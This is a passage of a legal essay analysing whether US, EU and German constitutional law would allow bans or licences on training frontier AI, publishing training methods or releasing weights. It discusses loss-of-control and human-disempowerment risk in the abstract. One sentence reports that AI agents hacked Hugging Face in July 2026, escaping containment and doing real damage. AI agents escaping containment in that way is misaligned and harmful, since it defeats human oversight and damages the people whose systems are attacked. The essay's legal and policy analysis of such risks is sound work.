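Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI by dividing a model into parts, and they expect courts to protect training algorithms but not weights. People write algorithms in ordinary programming languages, teach them to graduate students and argue about them, so a court would probably protect them as the Ninth Circuit protected Snuffle. Weights are trillions of numbers that nobody discusses one by one, and they are used to instruct a machine rather than to convey ideas to a person. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive although its lift shafts and fire exits are not.

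The half about weights is shakier. It treats weights like object code, whose status the Ninth Circuit left open. People can't read weights, but they can't read the grooves of a vinyl record either, and a ban on selling records would plainly restrict speech. A government could reply that a record stores something a musician chose to play, whereas no person chose what a model will output. That seems the better argument, but no court has tested it against a frontier model's weights, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, were still asking this April whether the First Amendment covers them.

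If weights count as speech, Mark and Scher think the government could still require a licence before a company releases a model. Courts call this an administrative prior restraint and allow it with safeguards, as they once did for boards that licensed films. Officials must apply clear standards and decide promptly. A company that is refused a licence must be able to go to court, where the government has to justify its refusal.

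That last safeguard is a problem for anyone who wants companies to prove that their systems are safe. Tegmark's comparison with nuclear reactors puts the burden of proof on the company. If the film-licensing rules applied, the government would have to prove the danger, and it would lose if no available test could settle the question. So premise 2, which supports the moral case for a ban, would weaken the government's case in court. The government could avoid this by keeping the licence content-neutral, because judges would not then require all these safeguards.

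The Trump administration has already stopped a release with much less procedure. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic blocked them for all users. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the administration gave no public explanation. The State Department had also used export controls against Bernstein, and the Ninth Circuit panel objected that those controls gave officials too much discretion.

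Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research would be the hardest measure to defend. Researchers publish their ideas in English and mathematics, so ordering them not to publish would be a classic prior restraint. Judge Warren knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, saw no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. They find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one.

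The revised version of the paper is more cautious. The first version's summary predicted that the First Amendment "likely protects model algorithms, but not weights". The new abstract of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) makes no prediction about weights and says that the Amendment "may provide some degree of protection for model algorithms or outputs", which would not rule out regulation. MIRI adds that Mark, who is not its employee, did most of the work, that the subject is outside its team's expertise, and that the analysis is a starting point. MIRI campaigns for a ban but, to its credit, doesn't claim that the law is settled in its favour.

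### The argument that AI is protected

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, thinks that judges should protect what chatbots write. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) starts with the rights of readers because that argument works even if a machine has no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, such as *Peking Review*. Barthold argues that if Americans have a right to read that magazine, they must also have a right to read what a language model writes. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, likewise says that although AI is not human, restricting it may raise serious constitutional issues when the restrictions affect human speakers or readers.

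This argument applies most directly to release, since users are then waiting to read something. A government that banned training could argue that people have a right to existing information but no right to have companies produce more. Barthold responds with *Smith v. California* (1959), which involved a Los Angeles bookseller convicted under a city ordinance for possessing an obscene book. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because a seller responsible for every book in his shop would stock fewer, and the public would lose access to lawful books. He argues that a government that pressures AI companies similarly restricts what everyone else can read.

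*Smith* gives Barthold less support against a limit on training, because Los Angeles was punishing a bookseller for the contents of a book. Barthold concedes that a state may regulate an AI company's cybersecurity and energy use, and a limit on computation looks more like an energy rule than a rule about what a chatbot may say. He could find better support in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use, so a government can violate the First Amendment by burdening the materials used for speech if it singles out the press. A limit on all large training runs avoids that objection better than one that applies only to language models.

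Barthold also argues that when companies choose training data, set a model's objectives and decide what it should refuse to discuss, their choices are as expressive as a newspaper editor's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the way social media companies select and rank posts as a protected editorial activity. Barthold recalls the Google image generator that drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024. People blamed Google for the pictures, which suggests that they saw Google's choices in them. Lawfare explained in August 2026 that some of these choices are in writing, because employees of AI companies draft long documents about the values and character a model should have.

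These points make it hard to defend a law that dictates the opinions in a model's output, but they don't give a company the right to use unlimited computing power, just as a newspaper's nearly absolute editorial freedom doesn't exempt its new printing plant from the building code.

The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?*, by the computer scientist Jeremy Straub, reaches the broader conclusion that restrictions on AI-generated material are presumptively invalid. Straub cites a 1972 decision in which the Supreme Court said that government may not restrict expression because of "its message, its ideas, its subject matter, or its content", and he reasons that such restrictions must at least restrict "content". By that reasoning, almost any rule that affects speech would be presumptively invalid, including a limit on loudspeakers, because it prevents some content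 from appearing. Judges ask whether the government chose the rule *because of* the content. Straub is also writing mainly about laws on how people use AI, where officials may well be concerned with what it produces.

The "right to compute" bears directly on AI training. Scientific American's essay imagines a law that prohibits AI models beyond a certain size. Defenders of such a law would say that it regulates computation and that any harm to artists is incidental. A government may ban lead paint, for example, even though painters have a First Amendment right to paint. Opponents would argue that generative AI exists largely to make prose, pictures, music and video, so limiting it would restrict expression in a way that is "far more than incidental". The essay leaves the question open, but notes that the computations steering a driverless car are purely functional. This makes a general right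 to compute harder to defend, because the same chips can be used for both functional and expressive purposes.

### Rulings and scholars on the other side

Salib (2024) argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. Many scholars assume that text as fluent as a chatbot's must be somebody's protected speech, but disagree about whose. Salib surveys proposals that it belongs to the programmers, or that a sufficiently complex AI might have rights of its own. If he is right that the outputs are unprotected, the argument that a training ban indirectly suppresses protected outputs fails.

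A federal judge in Florida took a similar view in 2025. A teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody*, which asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a language model classifies posts as hateful. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that example "at this stage of the litigation". The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

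Barthold replies that nobody doubts Jackson Pollock's paintings are protected, even though Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land. But Pollock looked at the finished canvas and decided to show it, whereas a company that releases a general chatbot never sees most of the sentences the chatbot will produce. Barthold's stronger argument is that judges would struggle to decide how much human choice is enough for protection.

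The other recent ruling protects companies from punishment for their opinions. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive publicly defended the refusal, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. In 2026 a federal court in California held that the label violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. The appeals court in Washington, which is hearing a related case, had refused to suspend the label. Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* notes that the California judge left open whether a company's choices about how people use its technology are themselves speech. Congress could therefore pass a general ban without conflicting with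 this ruling, but not one designed to hurt a company whose views it dislikes.

Legislators can't settle the matter by declaring that machines have no rights. A Minnesota bill, SF 4114, would do so, according to the National Constitution Center's *Minnesota considers banning free speech rights for artificial intelligence agents*. Its sponsor, Erin Maye Quade, says that AI programs "aren't people, they are platforms built by people". Her point could also support the argument in Barthold's brief, because the people who build platforms and the people who read them have First Amendment rights.

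### A ban on training above 10^25 operations

If a federal law permanently banned training any model with more than 10^25 operations, the government would first argue that the law does not restrict speech, because during training chips in a data centre multiply numbers for weeks and nobody receives a message. If the court accepted this argument, the government would need only a rational reason for the law and would almost certainly win.

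If the company instead persuaded the court that training is expressive because it produces something that writes, the judge would ask whether the law is content-based. A limit on operations applies equally to a chatbot, a weather model and a system that designs proteins, whatever they produce. It resembles a volume limit on outdoor music. Straub himself cites *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), in which the Supreme Court let New York City control the sound equipment at concerts in Central Park. O'Brien's test would therefore probably apply.

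Its first condition, the power to make the law, raises separate questions about Congress. The second is that the law must serve an important interest. Preventing mass death clearly qualifies, but the government must show that the danger is more than conjecture. To do so, it would cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), a decision Barthold thinks was a mistake. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, out of concern that China could collect data on the app's users. The Supreme Court assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. The justices deferred to a reasonable judgment about national security without requiring proof that China had already taken the data, and a court might treat a judgment about AI the same way.

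The third condition depends on why legislators acted. If they wanted to stop large models from persuading voters or spreading falsehoods, their interest would be in suppressing expression, and the law would probably fail. It would be more likely to survive if they cited hacking, weapons and loss of control instead. The Act's list of precursor characteristics is riskier in this respect than a compute threshold, because it includes deceiving humans, which a language model does with words.

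A permanent ban would have the most trouble with the fourth condition. Judges applying intermediate scrutiny don't require the mildest possible law, but they reject laws that restrict substantially more speech than necessary. Many models have already passed this threshold, and none has caused human extinction, so the company would argue that the law forbids a great many harmless models to prevent a few dangerous ones. The government could answer that a pause is short and that companies will soon be able to apply for licences. It could defend an indefinite moratorium by saying that the law will end once the danger has passed. To defend a permanent ban, it would have to explain why ignorance in 2026 justifies the same limit in 2080. A court would probably uphold the pause and the moratorium, and the company would have its best chance of winning against a permanent ban at this threshold.

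The government could improve its chances in court by limiting the permanent ban to superintelligence, as the Act does, and licensing weaker systems. Such a law would fit the danger better, although a vague definition of superintelligence would create due process problems.

The company might also call the law a prior restraint, since it prevents everything that a larger model would have written. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright moratorium on development would "riskily stray toward classic prior restraints". But in *Alexander v. United States* (1993), which they cite for the definition, the Court defined a prior restraint as an order that forbids "certain communications" in advance. The government had convicted the owner of a chain of adult bookshops of racketeering, then seized the chain and destroyed its stock. The Court held that this was not a prior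 restraint, because he remained free to sell other books. A company under a training limit could likewise publish anything it liked, including the output of smaller models.

### A ban on publishing training methods

A law might forbid researchers from publishing methods for training capable models with less computing power, because such methods would steadily make a compute threshold less effective.

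The government may restrict many experiments without raising a First Amendment problem. A virologist has no free-speech right to keep dangerous pathogens, and an AI researcher probably has no such right to train a forbidden model to see what happens. But a paper about training is clearly speech, and the government would be banning it because of what readers might learn. A law banning such papers would be content-based, because an official would have to read a paper to know whether the law covered it, so the O'Brien test would not apply.

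If the law punished researchers only after publication, a court would apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) as evidence that a security law can pass that test. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" for terrorist groups even when the support was training in how to resolve disputes peacefully, and the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher use the case to defend restrictions on releasing models, but it would be much weaker support for a ban on papers. The Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently of the groups, and someone who posts a paper publicly is speaking independently. The government would also have to explain how the law could achieve much while researchers in other countries kept publishing.

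To stop a paper before it appeared, the government would have to meet Stewart's standard of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Irreparable harm would be the easiest to show, because human extinction cannot be undone. Showing that the harm would be direct is much harder, because someone would have to read the paper, obtain a huge number of chips, train a model despite the ban and then lose control of it. Judge Warren accepted a similar chain of events in 1979, when a foreign government would have had to build the bomb, but in that case everyone agreed about what would happen if it exploded. The steps between reading a paper and losing control of a model also mean that the harm would not be immediate unless someone was ready to use the paper's method.

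The disagreement among experts matters most for the word *surely*. A judge who hears credible witnesses disagree as much as Tegmark and Ball do cannot find that anything will surely lead to catastrophe, least of all one paper. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems can escape containment and do real damage, which gives the government better evidence than Mark and Scher had a year earlier. That evidence should help to defend a training limit under intermediate scrutiny, but it does not come close to showing that a particular article would end the world.

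Someone who accepts premise 1 will find this standard absurd, because it appears to demand certainty before the government may prevent extinction. A test that American courts once used would suit them better. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court weighed the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, against the restriction on speech. This is an expected-value calculation. With about eight billion people alive, even a 0.01 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which might seem to justify suppressing a lot of computer science research.

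But the Court in *Dennis* used the test to uphold prison sentences for leaders of the American Communist Party, and in 1969, for cases about advocating lawbreaking, it replaced the test with a much stricter requirement of imminent lawless action. Under the *Dennis* test, a government can justify almost any censorship by claiming a small probability of a sufficiently bad outcome, and the people it censors may be the ones who could show that the probability is wrong. They include safety researchers, who need to read about training methods to find out whether a system can be controlled. This is a good reason to keep the standard high for publications, even if a much lower standard is acceptable for training runs.

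In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing for review before publishing it. Officials who want to keep training methods secret would do better to take this gentler approach, employing the researchers and having them sign such agreements first.

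## Powers, property and vague definitions in United States law

Congress almost certainly has the power to ban the training of advanced AI. The Constitution gives it no general power to protect public safety, so federal bans usually rest on its power to regulate commerce among the states, which the Supreme Court reads broadly. One of the two patients in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), Diane Monson, grew marijuana in California for her own medical use, as state law allowed. Federal agents destroyed her six plants, although she had not sold any marijuana or taken it across state lines. The Court ruled for the government, six to three, because the total amount of marijuana that people might grow at home can affect the national market.

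A company that trains a model on imported chips for customers in every state has a much weaker case than Monson. Even a hobbyist who trained a forbidden model at home and kept it there would probably lose, since Congress could reasonably expect such models to spread. The commerce power has limits, and in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Court struck down a ban on carrying guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. A university training a model for a noncommercial experiment might cite *Lopez*, but under *Raich*, making a marketable product counts as economic activity even when the maker never sells it.

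### What an agency could do without a new law

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The agency relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act. The Court said this phrase did not provide the "clear congressional authorization" needed for such a large change. Under this rule, known as the major questions doctrine, an agency may not settle a matter of great economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly given it the authority.

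Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that licensing AI models would raise a major question, and they note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They find no agency with the necessary authority. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes voluntary standards but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. Aviation and drug regulators can control AI in aircraft and medical devices, but not the training of a general-purpose model. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so officials can't count on a court to accept their stretching an old law to cover AI.

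The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would avoid this problem by creating a department for the purpose. The department would still have to write its rules, and Mark and Scher think ordinary procedure is far too slow for AI. The White House budget office may take 90 days to review a draft rule. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 if the rule is complex. The agency must respond to the comments, and the budget office may spend another 90 days on the final version. An agency that wants to put identical questions to ten or more companies or people also needs approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which Mark and Scher say can take 208 days. (The steps they list add up to 268 if the budget office uses all its time.)

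Congress can waive most of this. Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause", as aviation officials did in 2003 when they made rules for revoking pilots' licences on security grounds. An appeals court upheld those rules, although the September 11 attacks that prompted them had happened more than a year earlier. But another judge ruled against the federal mask mandate on public transport partly because health officials had misused the exception.

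Mark and Scher worry about delay because companies would keep building while officials wrote the rules. Under the Act, though, development stops until the department is ready, so each month of procedure lengthens the pause. A company could ask a court to order the department to act, since federal law lets judges compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". Officials who rushed to end the pause could also be sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because regulators had not explained the repeal adequately. Opponents of AI could use the same argument against weak safety rules if they could show that the rules harmed them.

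### What a president could do alone, and for how long

Presidents have no general power to shut down an industry in an emergency. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who wanted to stop AI training would therefore need a statute authorizing it.

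The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of private contracts, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. President Biden relied on it for Executive Order 14110, his 2023 order on AI safety, which nobody had challenged in court by the time Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher think a generous judge might let a president make cloud companies turn away customers the government had not vetted. But Congress wrote the act to increase supplies for national defence, and a ban on training would reduce them. Model weights are also hard to call a scarce material, because anyone who has them can copy them.

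The International Emergency Economic Powers Act goes further, because it allows a president to block transactions and the use of property. It applies only when a threat comes largely from abroad and a foreign country or citizen has an interest in the property. An American company training a model on its own chips seems to fall outside it, although a president might cite the company's foreign shareholders as a foreign interest. The act also exempts "informational materials", which could include model weights. Trump used it against TikTok in 2020, but judges blocked him, partly because of that exemption. Congress passed the law at issue in *TikTok v. Garland* four years later. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court also read the emergency act narrowly, holding that it does not authorise tariffs.

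During a war or threat of war, the Communications Act allows a president to close "any facility or station for wire communication". That might include a data centre, though applying a 1940s provision this broadly would invite the major questions objection. The power expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends.

An emergency under the economic powers act lasts one year, but the president can renew it any number of times. Congress can end it with a joint resolution, which the president may veto. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. So if a court accepted an emergency ban on AI, the ban could last for decades, but any new president could end it immediately.

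Export controls do not require an emergency, and the administration has already used them against Anthropic's models. They restrict transfers to foreigners, including those inside the United States, so they can make releasing a model impractical. They would not stop a company from training a model and using it privately with American staff.

### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". This could make a ban expensive, though it doesn't forbid one. Mark and Scher mention the subject only to warn that companies may claim compensation for money they have already spent on a model.

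Governments usually owe no compensation for forbidding a harmful use of property. Peter Mugler had built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, before the state banned the making of alcohol. The property was worth $10,000 as a brewery and at most $2,500 as anything else, but in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court held that Kansas did not have to pay him the difference. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), dealers in Native American artefacts had lawfully acquired objects containing eagle feathers before the government banned their sale. The Court ruled against the dealers because they could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them.

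To keep raisin prices up, a federal programme required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, which demanded 47 percent in one year. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for the growers Marvin and Laura Horne, holding that this was a taking, just as seizing land would be. The government could have limited how many raisins the Hornes grew, and they might have lost as much money that way, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution is "concerned with means as well as ends".

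A training ban resembles the ban in *Mugler* because the company keeps its chips and can use them to run existing models, forecast the weather or render films. The company could still argue that the ban goes too far under a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the owner's losses, the expectations behind the investment and the nature of the government's action. Investors in some AI companies would struggle to claim that they did not expect regulation if the chief executive had been asking for it. The Los Angeles Times names the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among those calling for more government oversight.

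The length of the ban affects whether owners must be compensated. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners could not build near Lake Tahoe for 32 months, and the Court refused to treat the delay as an automatic taking because the land would recover its value afterwards. The same reasoning should apply to a pause on AI. A permanent ban, however, could leave a specialised data centre with little value. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court held that a rule which destroys all the value of land usually requires payment, but added that owners of other kinds of property should expect new rules that might make their goods worthless. Chips and model weights belong in that less protected group, but the data centre's building and land do not.

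Inspections of data centres, which MIRI's draft treaty would require, should cost the government little in compensation to owners. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, but the Court said ordinary health and safety inspections could continue.

An order to destroy weights is harder to classify. The closest precedent is probably *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which Virginia ordered the owners of ornamental cedar trees to cut them down because they carried a fungus that was harmless to cedars but ruined apples. The Court allowed this without payment for the trees' lost value, because the state could sacrifice one kind of property to save another that it considered more important. Preventing mass death is a stronger reason than saving apples, so Congress could presumably order weights destroyed on the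 same terms. The company's best reply is that the fungus was known to ruin apples, whereas experts disagree about whether a given model is dangerous.

If the new department kept a copy of the weights and used it, the case would look more like *Horne*. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, so the government could owe a company a great deal of money if it built a project on that company's confiscated model. Ball fears that a ban would end in a government monopoly, and the Takings Clause would at least make creating one this way more expensive. Congress could reduce what the government owed by making disclosure a condition of future licences, because the Court also held in *Monsanto* that a company has little claim to compensation if it submits secrets knowing how the government may use them.

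The Act's forfeiture clause is different because it punishes a violation. A government that lawfully confiscates property used in an offence owes no compensation, even if the owner is innocent. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that Michigan owed Tina Bennis nothing for her share of a car in which her husband had met a prostitute. A cloud company that rented chips to a violator would therefore want Congress to add an exception for innocent owners. Congress may not punish training that was legal when it took place, but it could forbid companies to keep developing or distributing the resulting model.

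The main limit on forfeiture is the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government sought all of the $357,144 in lawful cash that Hosep Bajakajian had tried to take out of the country without declaring it. The Court held that forfeiting the full amount would be grossly disproportionate to a reporting offence. No forfeiture seems disproportionate to deliberately building a machine that could kill everyone, but taking a company's whole business might well be excessive if it had slightly exceeded the compute threshold with a harmless model.

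### What a criminal law has to tell people

A criminal law violates due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets prosecutors decide for themselves whom to charge. Judges call such a law void for vagueness.

A compute threshold avoids most of this trouble. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations. A company can do this calculation before it starts training. Congress would have to settle some details, such as whether later adjustments to a finished model count towards the total. S. 2938, another Senate bill, defines advanced AI as a system trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to Congress Docket, so developers could not avoid the definition by changing the kind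 of arithmetic they use. The bill defines superintelligence by its capabilities, including "long-term autonomous operation".

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also uses a capability test, and developers could go to prison for misjudging whether a system could disempower humanity. No machine has disempowered humanity, and people disagree about what that would look like. Some might say it had happened once governments and companies routinely followed a machine's advice. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar also listed "undermining the U.S. government", a phrase an opponent could apply to a chatbot that spread doubts about an election.

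A company would probably cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law gave longer sentences to people with previous convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The Supreme Court struck down that clause as too vague because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. Deciding whether a model could overthrow the government if it tried seems to require similar guesswork. The government could reply that *Johnson* left intact the many laws that apply a standard of risk to what a defendant actually did, and that a jury in an AI case could examine a real model and its test results.

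Another useful precedent for the government is *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952). A trucking company sent a load of carbon bisulphide, a highly flammable liquid, through the Holland Tunnel, where it exploded and injured about sixty people. A regulation required drivers of such trucks to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable". The company argued that this was too vague, but the Court disagreed, saying that someone who deliberately goes very close to forbidden conduct takes the risk of crossing the line. A developer who knows that its next model may be superintelligent is in a similar position. The Act's recklessness requirement also weakens a vagueness challenge, because prosecutors would have to show that the developer knew about the risk.

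The Act would therefore probably survive a challenge from a company that had ignored alarming results from its own tests. It would be most vulnerable to a challenge from a company whose model had passed every available test but turned out to be illegal. If no test can show that a system is safe, as premise 2 holds, even a careful company can't always learn whether it is breaking the law. The department could give companies fair warning by publishing a list of tests and promising not to prosecute anyone whose model passed them, but a supporter of the ban who accepts premise 2 would not trust the tests.

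Congress could require a licence to train models above a compute threshold, and reserve prison for people who train them without a licence or ignore a direct order to stop. Developers would then know whether they were breaking the law without having to predict whether a model could disempower humanity, and harmless models above the threshold would not all be banned.

Companies would also be entitled to a fair procedure. Mark and Scher think companies have no fundamental right to innovate, so a ban on training needs only a rational basis under this part of the Constitution. Once a company holds a licence, however, the government can't take it away without due process. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended an uninsured clergyman's driving licence after a child cycled into the side of his car, without first considering whether he might be at fault. The Court held that he should have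 had a hearing before the suspension. Mark and Scher suggest that AI licences should expire unless companies renew them, so that no one acquires a permanent entitlement.

Officials may act first and hold the hearing later if the danger is urgent, as they do when they seize rotten food. This suggests they should disconnect a suspect AI model immediately but hold a hearing before destroying its weights, unless keeping the weights would be dangerous. The company could get a disconnected model back if the officials were wrong.

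### State rights to compute

In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute". The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires limits on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. This test is close to the strict scrutiny that federal courts apply to content-based speech laws, and it protects hardware, algorithms and quantum computers. The legislators based the right on property as well as free expression, and the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) is in a chapter about agency actions that affect private property.

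The right protects only lawful uses, so a state that made certain training runs a crime could argue that the right no longer covered them, though a judge might find that argument circular. The act's examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. Preventing a catastrophe would surely qualify too, and the act's preamble acknowledges that some uses of powerful computers may endanger public safety. The act also requires anyone who runs critical infrastructure with AI to write a risk management policy.

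Other states have moved more slowly. Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* reported similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, and one in Idaho that failed in committee. *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, from ALEC Action, a group that promotes conservative state laws, urged New Hampshire to become the second state, after Montana, with such a law. The bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. *Right to Compute Explained*, from State Policy Network, which also supports these laws, lists Ohio's bill as introduced.

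None of these measures could block a federal ban. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, and federal agents destroyed Monson's marijuana even though it was legal in California. Montana's act binds only state and local government and provides that nothing in it preempts federal laws.

Montana could still refuse to help. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state officers to carry out a federal programme, in that case background checks on handgun buyers. When states stopped enforcing marijuana laws, the federal ban became much harder to enforce, because federal agents can't visit every grower. A ban on advanced AI would be much easier for them to enforce without state help while training a forbidden model required an enormous data centre, because there would be only a few to visit.

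## Other constitutions, treaties, and whether any ban can be permanent

Many European constitutions explicitly protect scientific research, which the American one does not. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13* collects such clauses from Finland, Greece, Italy, Poland and several other countries. A laboratory in one of these countries would therefore only have to show a judge that training a model is research, rather than that it is a kind of speech, and the government would then have to justify stopping it.

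### The European Union

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights begins, "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint." The article's official explanation permits the same limits on this freedom that the European Convention on Human Rights permits on free expression, including limits for public safety and national security. Under Article 52, any limit on a Charter right must also have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be a necessary and proportionate way to serve the general interest or protect other people's rights.

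A ban on training above a compute threshold would have a clear legal basis, and preventing mass death is in the general interest. Researchers could still publish, study existing models and train smaller ones, so the essence of the right would probably remain intact. A laboratory's stronger argument would be that the ban is unnecessary because nobody has proved the danger.

European judges have rejected a similar argument. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in animal feed, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Pfizer, which made it, sued. In 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban, although scientists had not proved the link. It held that regulators may not act on a purely hypothetical risk but need not wait until people fall ill. Expert disagreement about AI would therefore not defeat a ban. But under EU law, regulators should revisit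 precautionary measures as the science improves, which a permanent ban would not allow.

The Charter binds EU institutions, and national governments only when they apply EU law. An EU-wide ban on AI would be EU law, so Article 13 would apply to it. This holds despite an argument, noted by the northern Italian institute Eurac Research, that the article matters little in practice because the EU has only modest powers over science. The ban would also go well beyond the current AI Act, which exempts models that developers build solely for scientific research.

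### Germany

Germany's Basic Law allows ordinary legislation to limit free speech, but it includes no such permission for Article 5(3), which declares that "research and teaching shall be free". The government may therefore restrict research only to protect something else that the constitution protects, such as life or property. The restriction must also be proportionate, which means that it works, that no milder measure would work equally well, and that the burden is not excessive for what it achieves.

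The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010) applied this test to genetically modified crops. Growers had to enter their fields in a register that was partly public online. They could owe compensation if their pollen contaminated a neighbour's crop, even if they had done nothing wrong, and universities running field trials faced the same liability. The state of Saxony-Anhalt argued that this would make such trials very difficult, if not impossible. The court upheld all the rules. It said that the legislature has "a particular duty of care" while the long-term consequences of a technology remain scientifically unsettled, and stressed that a released organism may be impossible to recover. Model weights may also be impossible to recover once people have copied them.

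But those rules let the research continue. The judges pointed out that the law still generally permitted genetic engineering and did not require precautions so absolute that they amounted to a ban. They also described the EU's step-by-step principle, which lets researchers loosen containment only if an evaluation of the previous step shows that it is safe to go on. A laboratory challenging an AI ban would surely propose the same arrangement as a milder alternative. It would work as well as a ban only if somebody could tell when the next step was safe, and under premise 2, nobody can.

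Companies would have a weaker claim than universities, because the court did not extend academic freedom to work done exclusively for profit. They would have to rely on the freedom to practise an occupation, which parliament can limit for less weighty reasons.

Earlier in 2010, the same court, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, refused to hear a complaint about a new collider at the CERN physics laboratory (*Nichtannahmebeschluss*, 2010). A German woman living in Zurich feared that the collider would create tiny black holes, which might destroy the Earth within five years. She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to press for lower collision energies until experiments had refuted the danger. The court said she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", according to the translation in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

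The judges' reasoning helps supporters of an AI ban more than the result does. They wrote that the greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that science must have practically ruled out any harm of "apocalyptic" proportions. If experts seriously discuss a way such harm could happen, or cannot fully exclude one, the government must take suitable precautions and stop any part it plays in the dangerous activity. Citizens have to accept a risk only when it is too remote to raise reasonable scientific doubt about safety. The judges put the collider in this category because cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere, and because dense stars that such black holes would have destroyed still exist.

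Nobody can offer that kind of reassurance about superintelligence, because no superintelligence has ever existed. Even at Ball's estimate of 0.01 percent, it is hard to say that a catastrophe is practically ruled out. A German parliament could cite the order to defend a ban, and a citizen might cite it to challenge a government-funded superintelligence project.

The order would be much less useful for forcing parliament to stop private companies. German courts find that the state has failed to protect life only if it has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate, and they leave disputed science to the executive. The order also carries limited weight because a panel of three judges issued it and found the complaint inadmissible.

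In a 1978 case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court said that parliament may have to reconsider a law if unforeseen developments undermine the reasons for it. That case was about a law permitting a technology, but the principle should apply equally to a law banning one. A German ban would then be constitutional only while the danger lasted, even if its text set no condition for ending it.

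### The United Nations covenant

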